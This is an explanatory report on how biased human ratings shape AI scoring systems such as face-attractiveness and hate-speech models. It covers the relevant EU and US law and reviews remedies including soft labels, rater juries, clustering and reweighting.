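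The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban would not normally apply to a beauty model, because the model can score one ethnic group lower without putting anyone in an ethnic category.

A third ban concerns social scoring, which means evaluating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, including predicted ones. It applies if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. The ban might cover a service that kept a "trustworthiness" score for each user and sold it to landlords, but probably not one that gave a single attractiveness score from one selfie.

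### Duties for systems used in hiring

Systems that companies use to select job applicants count as high-risk under the AI Act, whatever trait they score. Article 10 requires their providers to manage training and test data appropriately, and several of its requirements bear directly on ratings:

- Providers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation, labelling and aggregation.
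- They must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.
- They must look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them.
- The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

The second requirement could be the most useful for challenging an invalid score. A provider that trained a "competence" model on strangers' impressions would have to explain why those impressions measure competence. The last requirement is harder to apply, because the average of 60 people's opinions can be free of recording errors and still reflect a prejudice they share.

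None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties for employment and biometrics now start on 2 December 2027 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). High-risk systems built into products such as toys and lifts have until 2 August 2028. The bans described above still apply, because "Nothing already in force was rolled back" (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

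The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. To check whether its model gives lower scores to an ethnic group, a company needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its test photographs, which is sensitive data under EU law. An existing permission to use such data to find and correct bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems, if the data are strictly necessary and they follow the safeguards.

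The Act does not list dating apps or face-rating apps as high-risk, but they could still count as high-risk if they inferred emotions or sorted people by protected characteristics.

### Data-protection rights over an opinion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers opinions about an identifiable person as well as facts. In the Nowak case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an attractiveness score that a company stores with someone's account is that person's data. The person can ask for a copy and, in many circumstances, require the company to delete it.

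Correcting a score is harder. The court said in Nowak that whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which they were collected, so an exam candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers. A user could presumably make a company correct a score that came from somebody else's photograph. But to show that a properly calculated 3.6 should have been a 4.2, the user would need a true value to compare it with.

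The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, and one of its examples is online recruitment without human involvement. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same could apply to a vendor's interview score if it largely determines whom an employer rejects. In another credit case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. An honest explanation of a model trained on ratings would arguably have to mention the raters.

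A face-rating app for adults is less likely to fall under these restrictions, because a low score usually has no legal or comparable effect. The company still needs a legal basis to process the photograph, such as the user's consent.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires social platforms to describe the main criteria by which they recommend content. If attractiveness were one of TikTok's main criteria in Europe, the company would have to disclose it. 24 Horas reports that on 6 November 2026 the European Commission formally accused TikTok of breaching the Act over design features that may encourage compulsive use, not over how it treats people's looks.

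### US law on hiring scores

US federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and, for people aged 40 or over, age, but it does not generally prohibit them from preferring attractive applicants. An employer can break the law without meaning to discriminate. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court recognised the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group is illegal unless the employer can show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business.

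This doctrine can apply to a beauty score that never refers to a group. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Hamel and Busch's SCUT-trained model, which scored Middle Eastern faces highest on average and Southeast Asian faces lowest, can illustrate it. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the selection rates at three cut-offs would be:

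| Middle Eastern faces selected | Southeast Asian faces selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.31 |

All three ratios are below 0.8, although the gap between the average scores was small. The ratios for real applicants could differ, but an employer that used such a score to fill a warehouse job would have trouble showing that the score was necessary.

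Enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the law, and applicants can still sue, but they must first find out that a score existed and then obtain enough data to show its effect on a group.

Since 2020 Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain in general terms what the AI evaluates and obtain their consent. Since January 2026 it has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. Auditors must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and employers must publish a summary, but the city sets no minimum ratio between groups' results. California's 2025 employment regulations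 warn that systems analysing facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate.

### Scores that disadvantage no protected group

Suppose an employer's model gives every ethnic group, sex and age group the same average attractiveness score, and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 3. In most places, discrimination law would do little to help an applicant rejected as unattractive. But France's labour code bans employers from discriminating by physical appearance, and Washington, D.C., bans discrimination by "personal appearance". In either place, the applicant would not need to show that the score disadvantaged any other protected group.

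A normality score could also raise a problem under disability law. US disability regulations count "cosmetic disfigurement" as a physical impairment, and the law also protects people whom an employer treats as impaired. Applicants with facial differences might therefore have a claim if an employer rejected them because a model scored their faces as abnormal, even though nobody had given the model information about disability.

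Other laws apply whichever group a person belongs to. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will cover this employer's model because it selects job applicants, and the GDPR covers the stored scores. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, which could affect apps that measure jawlines and eye angles. But that law regulates the collection of the scan, so an app with consent can still rate the user as unattractive.

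US consumer law can apply to false claims about a score. EPIC's *In re HireVue* sets out the tests that the FTC applies. A practice is deceptive if a company makes claims to consumers without a "reasonable basis". It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A company that advertised strangers' average opinion as a scientific measurement of beauty could fail the first test. The second would require evidence of injury, which researchers have not yet produced for face-rating apps. An adult who knowingly asks how 60 strangers would rate them would have little basis for a complaint about a low score.

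## What can be done about biased labels

Developers can try to reduce label bias by choosing different raters, combining the ratings differently, adjusting the training data afterwards, or deciding not to produce a score.

An invented example can show how the methods differ. Six people judge whether a comment joking about a religious minority is offensive. The two who belong to the minority say yes, and the other four say no. A majority vote labels the comment "not offensive", and the label doesn't record the disagreement.

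### Changing who rates

If four of the six raters had belonged to the minority, and people in each group had answered as before, the majority label would have been "offensive". In *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, Balayn and Bozzon (2019) therefore recommend settling, before collecting any ratings, who will use the system, which of their characteristics influence their opinions, and how many raters of each kind to recruit.

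In a collection of 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each with ten toxicity ratings, 1,862 of the roughly 3,500 raters were aged 18 to 30 and only 30 were over 60. If every rater had judged the same number of comments, chosen at random, about 8 percent of the comments would have had a rating from someone over 60.

Balayn and Bozzon trained one classifier on majority labels and another on individual ratings together with the raters' characteristics. The first was worst at predicting the opinions of raters who often disagreed with the majority, and the second partly closed this gap. But the second performed less evenly than the first across groups defined by age, gender and education, though some of these groups were too small for reliable results. Still, a developer who checks only one way of grouping raters could miss that a new method performs less evenly across other groups.

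Recruiting a better pool of raters can correct the omission of people who understand a dialect or who will use the system. It cannot remove stereotypes that the new raters share with the old ones. Age and ethnicity also predict a person's views only roughly, as the dispute over rater demographics showed.

### Giving weight to the people a comment targets

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because it affects them and they know such statements from experience. But the pool of annotators may include few of them, so the researchers built a system that predicts their judgements.

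One model predicts how offensive a particular rater would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its input is the text and a description of the rater, including demographics and answers to a short survey about life online. A second model identifies the group the text targets, and the system then predicts the ratings of raters from that group.

For individual raters, the average error was 0.69 points, compared with 0.88 for a model given no information about the rater. For the average rating by members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Identifying the targeted groups was harder. In the 100 texts that the researchers checked by hand, the system identified them exactly in 58 and at least partly in 81.

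For the invented comment, the system would predict "offensive" if it recognised which minority the joke was about. It can therefore correct cases where an informed minority is in the pool but is outvoted. Members of a group disagree with each other, and Fleisig and colleagues warn against assigning a single opinion to all of them. They recommend using the predictions to find texts that need more ratings from a community, not to replace its members.

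The idea is hard to apply to faces. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Chinese women favoured White British men over Chinese men more strongly than White British women did. Giving more weight to raters who shared the men's ethnicity would have widened the gap.

### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer. For the invented comment it is one-third "offensive" and two-thirds "not offensive". For a yes-or-no question, training usually reduces this quantity, averaged over all comments:

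loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Here q is the share of raters who said "offensive" and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. With a soft label, q is one-third, and the loss is lowest when p is also one-third. The majority label replaces q with zero, so training pushes p towards zero.

Soft labels also work for scores, and would distinguish the two faces in the first section that both averaged 3.2. But a soft label based on only a few raters is imprecise. The one-third for the comment has a standard error of 19 percentage points. A soft label also doesn't show who dissented, so two careless raters would have produced the same label as the two members of the minority.

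Models of individual raters keep that information. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a network with one output per rater. Most of the network is shared, so what it learns from one rater's labels also helps it predict the others'. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of 18 raters had labelled each post for hate speech. The network predicted all 18 raters' labels for each post and took the majority.

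The new shared network had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a network trained on majority labels, and took only about two minutes longer to train. The F1 score combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. Training a separate network for each rater gave a lower score of 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled few posts. On a collection of posts labelled for six emotions by 82 raters, the shared network did better than the one trained on majority labels for only two of the emotions.

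The predictions were more useful for measuring uncertainty. On Gab, the spread of the predicted answers matched the real raters' disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did, so a website could use the spread to send disputed posts to a human moderator. But the F1 comparison treats majority labels as correct, and a website that takes the majority of the predicted answers still outvotes the two dissenters.

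Researchers now often treat predicting soft labels and predicting individual raters' labels as separate problems. In the competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), teams had to predict the spread of answers in one task and particular raters' answers in another. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a large language model can predict a rater's labels from examples in its prompt, and that combining these predictions gives competitive soft labels.

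Neither approach helps if all the raters share a prejudice. If all six people had called the joke harmless, the soft label would have been zero percent "offensive", and a model of each rater would have learned to call it harmless too.

### Choosing a jury

A soft label leaves open whose opinion should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide this openly by filling 12 jury seats, for example with four Black women and eight people of any background. The system picks matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

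In the table, jurors from each group vote the way the six raters did.

| Method | Result for the invented comment |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not offensive |
| Soft label | 33% offensive |
| Jury with 4 of 12 seats for the minority | Not offensive, by 8 to 4 |
| Jury with 7 of 12 seats for the minority | Offensive, by 7 to 5 |

The ratings are the same in every row. The verdict changes with the number of seats, which the developer has to choose and defend.

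Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White people on the juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, who were 74 percent White. On average, the juries changed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. The system that predicted the chosen jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

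The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the changed decisions were better, because there was no independent standard to judge them by. Some of the changes may also have come from the new model, since the researchers compared it with a standard classifier rather than with their own system using the original mix of raters.

Juries let a developer replace the majority that happens to be in the dataset with one they can justify, but they can also make matters worse. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform might blame a jury for decisions that are the platform's own responsibility. They recommend publishing each jury's composition. Developers can also choose only jurors who resemble the raters in the dataset, so if all of those raters share a prejudice, every possible jury will have it too.

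### Grouping raters who agree

Juries require information about raters' backgrounds, which many datasets lack. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, need only an anonymous number for each rater. Their method has four steps:

1. For each pair of raters, it measures agreement on the items that both have labelled.
2. It sorts raters who tend to agree into the same cluster, usually making three clusters.
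3. It takes a majority vote within each cluster and trains a model to predict every cluster's answer.
4. For a new item, the predicted answers of the clusters are the votes that decide the label.

Belay and colleagues gathered 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. They could cluster raters in the 15 datasets that had more raters than ratings per item. In all 15, a network with one output per cluster scored higher than one trained on majority labels, and in 11 it also scored higher than one with an output per rater.

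Some of the largest gains are weak evidence about clustering. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label models had F1 scores of 23.5 and 26.5, averaged over the three possible answers. A model that always gave the most common answer would score about 23.7 and 26.5. The majority-label models had probably failed to learn the task, so almost any working method would have beaten them. As in the Gab experiment, the test counted the majority's answer as correct.

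Clustering can give a consistent minority more influence, because each cluster gets one vote regardless of size. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, a cluster with 1,266 ratings counted as much as one with 9,736. But agreement alone doesn't show whether the raters in a small cluster understand something the others miss or have misread the instructions. Voting also doesn't remove a prejudice that all the clusters share.

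### Publishing individual ratings

All these methods depend on information that many developers discard or keep private. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in published datasets, and each more detailed level makes more remedies possible.

| What the developer publishes | What other people can then do |
|---|---|
| One combined label per item | Train on the label as it is |
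| The share of raters who gave each answer | Train on soft labels |
| Every rating, with an anonymous number for each rater | Model individual raters or cluster them |
| Every rating, with information about the raters | Choose juries or give weight to a targeted group |

Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to publish individual ratings, include raters' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited raters and assigned work to them. Publishing this information lets other people look for bias, though it doesn't correct it. Gaps in MEBeauty's rater information make bias difficult to look for in that dataset.

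Collecting personal information about raters puts their privacy at risk. In the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used, raters had answered questions about their race, sexuality, religion, politics and online habits. More than 91 percent of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to only one rater. Removing names would therefore do little to stop someone who knew a few facts about a rater from finding out the rest or seeing how that person had judged racist comments.

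Developers can reduce the risk by collecting less information about raters. Fleisig and colleagues found that three questions, about the rater's race, whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, and which social media they used, predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographic questions. The average error was 0.79 points in both cases, compared with 0.69 when the researchers used all the demographic and survey questions. Publishing only anonymous numbers is safer still and is enough for clustering.

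### Information or carelessness

Researchers disagree about how much of this variation between raters is worth keeping. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that raters' disagreements contain information because raters draw on different experiences. The arguments against keeping it are that some raters click without reading, that unclear instructions lead people to answer different questions, and that a website must either remove a comment or leave it up.

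Both descriptions can fit the same dataset, as an expert's review of the posts about sexism showed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if developers can resolve it by fixing mistakes or improving the instructions, and "signal" if it comes from raters' beliefs and experiences.

Asking a rater the same question twice is one way to tell careless errors from real disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who first agrees that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and later denies it. A lapse of attention is a likely explanation. But if two raters consistently give different answers, repetition cannot show whether they hold different opinions or one of them has misunderstood the task.

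Asking raters for reasons can help separate errors from valid differences in labelling. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), raters labelled how two sentences were logically related, explained each label, and then judged whether the explanations were valid. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for telling errors from valid differences, but people did better. The procedure is less dependable for labelling offensiveness, because raters who share a prejudice may accept each other's bad reasons.

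Another clue is whether the dissenters have something in common. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of raters has its own correct answer to every item, and that a rater either gives this answer or responds carelessly. The paper's program estimates both the groups' answers and how often each rater is careless. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. An older method that assumes one correct answer for everyone reached 0.58, partly because it counts consistent dissent as carelessness.

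The simulated raters behaved exactly as the program assumes, which real people do not. The program was also less accurate for the minority. Each item had five ratings, so about a third of the items would have had none from a minority rater. Because the program allows each group only one correct answer, it treats a thoughtful dissenter within a group as careless.

Deleting items that look mislabelled is riskier. Some automatic checks flag an item if a model gives its label a low probability throughout training. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) found that in three collections of social media posts, these probabilities were lower where raters disagreed more, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. A developer who deleted the flagged posts would therefore delete many disputed ones.

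Anand and colleagues also trained a model on individual ratings. The new model was more confident about the minority's answers on posts where the first model gave the majority's answer a probability below one-half. They take this as evidence that the new model learns from votes that majority labels leave out. But two of the collections had only two possible answers, so the first model must already have favoured the minority's answer on those posts. The comparison is better evidence that some majority labels are doubtful than that the new model learned from the omitted votes.

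Even when a disagreement is clearly genuine, the website still has to decide whether to remove the comment. Instead of following the majority, it can weight each possible mistake by how bad it would be. The website has to choose these weights itself, because the soft label gives only the share of raters who found the comment offensive, here one-third. Suppose it considers offending one reader three times as bad as depriving one reader of a harmless joke. If readers react as the six raters did, the expected harm per reader is 3 × 1/3 = 1 if the comment stays up and 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 if it is removed. The website should then remove the comment, although most raters found it harmless.

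### Correcting labels by reweighting

If better ratings are not available, a developer can change how much each existing rating counts in training. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* describes a way to do this without changing the labels. The method starts from a fairness rule, such as that a group should get "yes" predictions as often as everyone else. It trains a classifier, measures how far the classifier departs from the rule, adjusts the weights of the training examples and trains the classifier again.

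In an earlier example, raters called 60 percent of one group's faces friendly and 40 percent of another's. Suppose the developer believes that the true rate in the second group is also 60 percent. The weights for that group's faces are:

"friendly" label: e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

"not friendly" label: 1 / (1 + e^λ)

The program searches for the value of λ that closes the gap. If the photographs reveal nothing except group membership, λ is about 0.81, which gives weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The "friendly" labels then make up 0.4 × 0.69 / (0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 0.31) = 60 percent of the group's total weight.

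The method assumes that the true labels obey the fairness rule and that the observed labels are as close to the true ones as the bias allows. If so, training on the reweighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a shift in how much each kind of example counts. If the groups really do differ, it introduces bias instead of removing it.

In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers changed a random 20 percent of the training labels to "2". A classifier trained on these labels got 88.2 percent of the test digits right. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 percent, close to the 97.9 percent of a classifier trained on the true labels. But the researchers gave the program the assumption that 10 percent of the digits should be 2s, which they knew from the original labels. Nobody has a corresponding figure for how many people in a group are truly friendly-looking.

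On real data, the method made prediction rates more equal between groups but usually increased the number of errors. In a test that predicted which communities had high crime rates, a measure of inequality between groups fell from 0.421 to 0.011, while the error rate, measured against the original labels, rose from 11.6 to 30.1 percent. If those labels are biased, some of the extra errors are corrections, but the test can't show how many.

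Reweighting can therefore remove a gap that a developer has good reason to consider false, but it cannot supply that reason.

### What the ratings alone cannot show

The rating formula showed that averages cannot separate a shared prejudice from a real difference. The other statistical methods cannot either, as a comparison of two imaginary populations shows. In both, raters score a group's faces at 3.0 on average.

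| | Score if group did not matter | Shared prejudice | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| Population B | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

If individual raters also vary in the same way in both populations, the two sets of ratings look identical. Any calculation that uses only the ratings, whether it produces an average, a soft label, a cluster or a jury's verdict, must then give the same result for both, so it cannot show that population A is prejudiced and population B is not.

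Chew and colleagues' measurement model has the same property, because it counts any error that all raters make on an item as part of the item's true value.

A second pool of raters helps only partly. If one pool lowers a group's scores by 0.4 points and another by 0.1, comparing their scores reveals the 0.3-point difference, but not that both pools are prejudiced or which is closer to a fair judgement.

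To go further, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings. That evidence could be a record, such as tax data to check guesses about income, or an experiment like those in which researchers told raters a tweet's dialect or edited one feature of a face.

An experiment can measure how skin colour affects attractiveness ratings, but whether to remove that effect is a moral decision. A dating service can decide that skin colour should not determine who sees a profile, without claiming to know how attractive anyone really is.

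### Not building the score

Developers can also decide not to rate people at all. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge thoughtful arguments for removing AI from some social systems, and they propose juries only for cases where improving the AI is the better course.

The case against building a score is strongest when the score has no valid use, as with a lender's "trustworthiness" score based on faces. A score built for a harmless use can also be put to harmful ones. Wouters and colleagues could turn away the recruiters who were interested in Biometric Mirror, but a company that sells access to a face-scoring service has less control over what its customers do. If a developer cannot rule out that the raters shared a prejudice, the model may apply that prejudice to everyone it scores, including people who never agreed to be rated.

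There are good arguments on the other side. People judge each other's faces anyway, and an auditor can examine a model more easily than a thousand interviewers. Psychologists use models of first impressions to study stereotypes, and surgeons may want to know how strangers will react to a patient's face. Some adults want to know how others see them. Companies also argue that a competitor will build whatever they refuse to, but that is a prediction, and it doesn't make the score more useful.

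The strength of these arguments differs between comments and faces. A large website has to decide which comments to remove, and without a classifier it would need far more moderators or would leave more abuse online. Using imperfect labels may be better than either. An employer doesn't need to know how attractive an applicant is, so it loses little by leaving out the score and removes one source of discrimination. The surgeon's and the psychologist's uses fall between these two cases, because both can say what they need the opinions for and can keep the scores out of other decisions.

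A common response to criticism of beauty apps is to make the score more inclusive by using more varied faces and raters. A model trained on many Black faces should make fewer arbitrary errors about them, and recruiting a wider range of raters makes the score less dependent on one group's taste.

Even if the developer succeeds completely and every ethnic group, sex and age group has the same average and spread of scores, 100 out of 1,000 users with different scores will still be in the lowest tenth. They may be people with scars, asymmetrical faces or features that few raters like. Adding a point to everyone's score would raise the numbers without changing anyone's rank. Any score that ranks people by beauty will put some of them at the bottom, though better ratings can change which ones.
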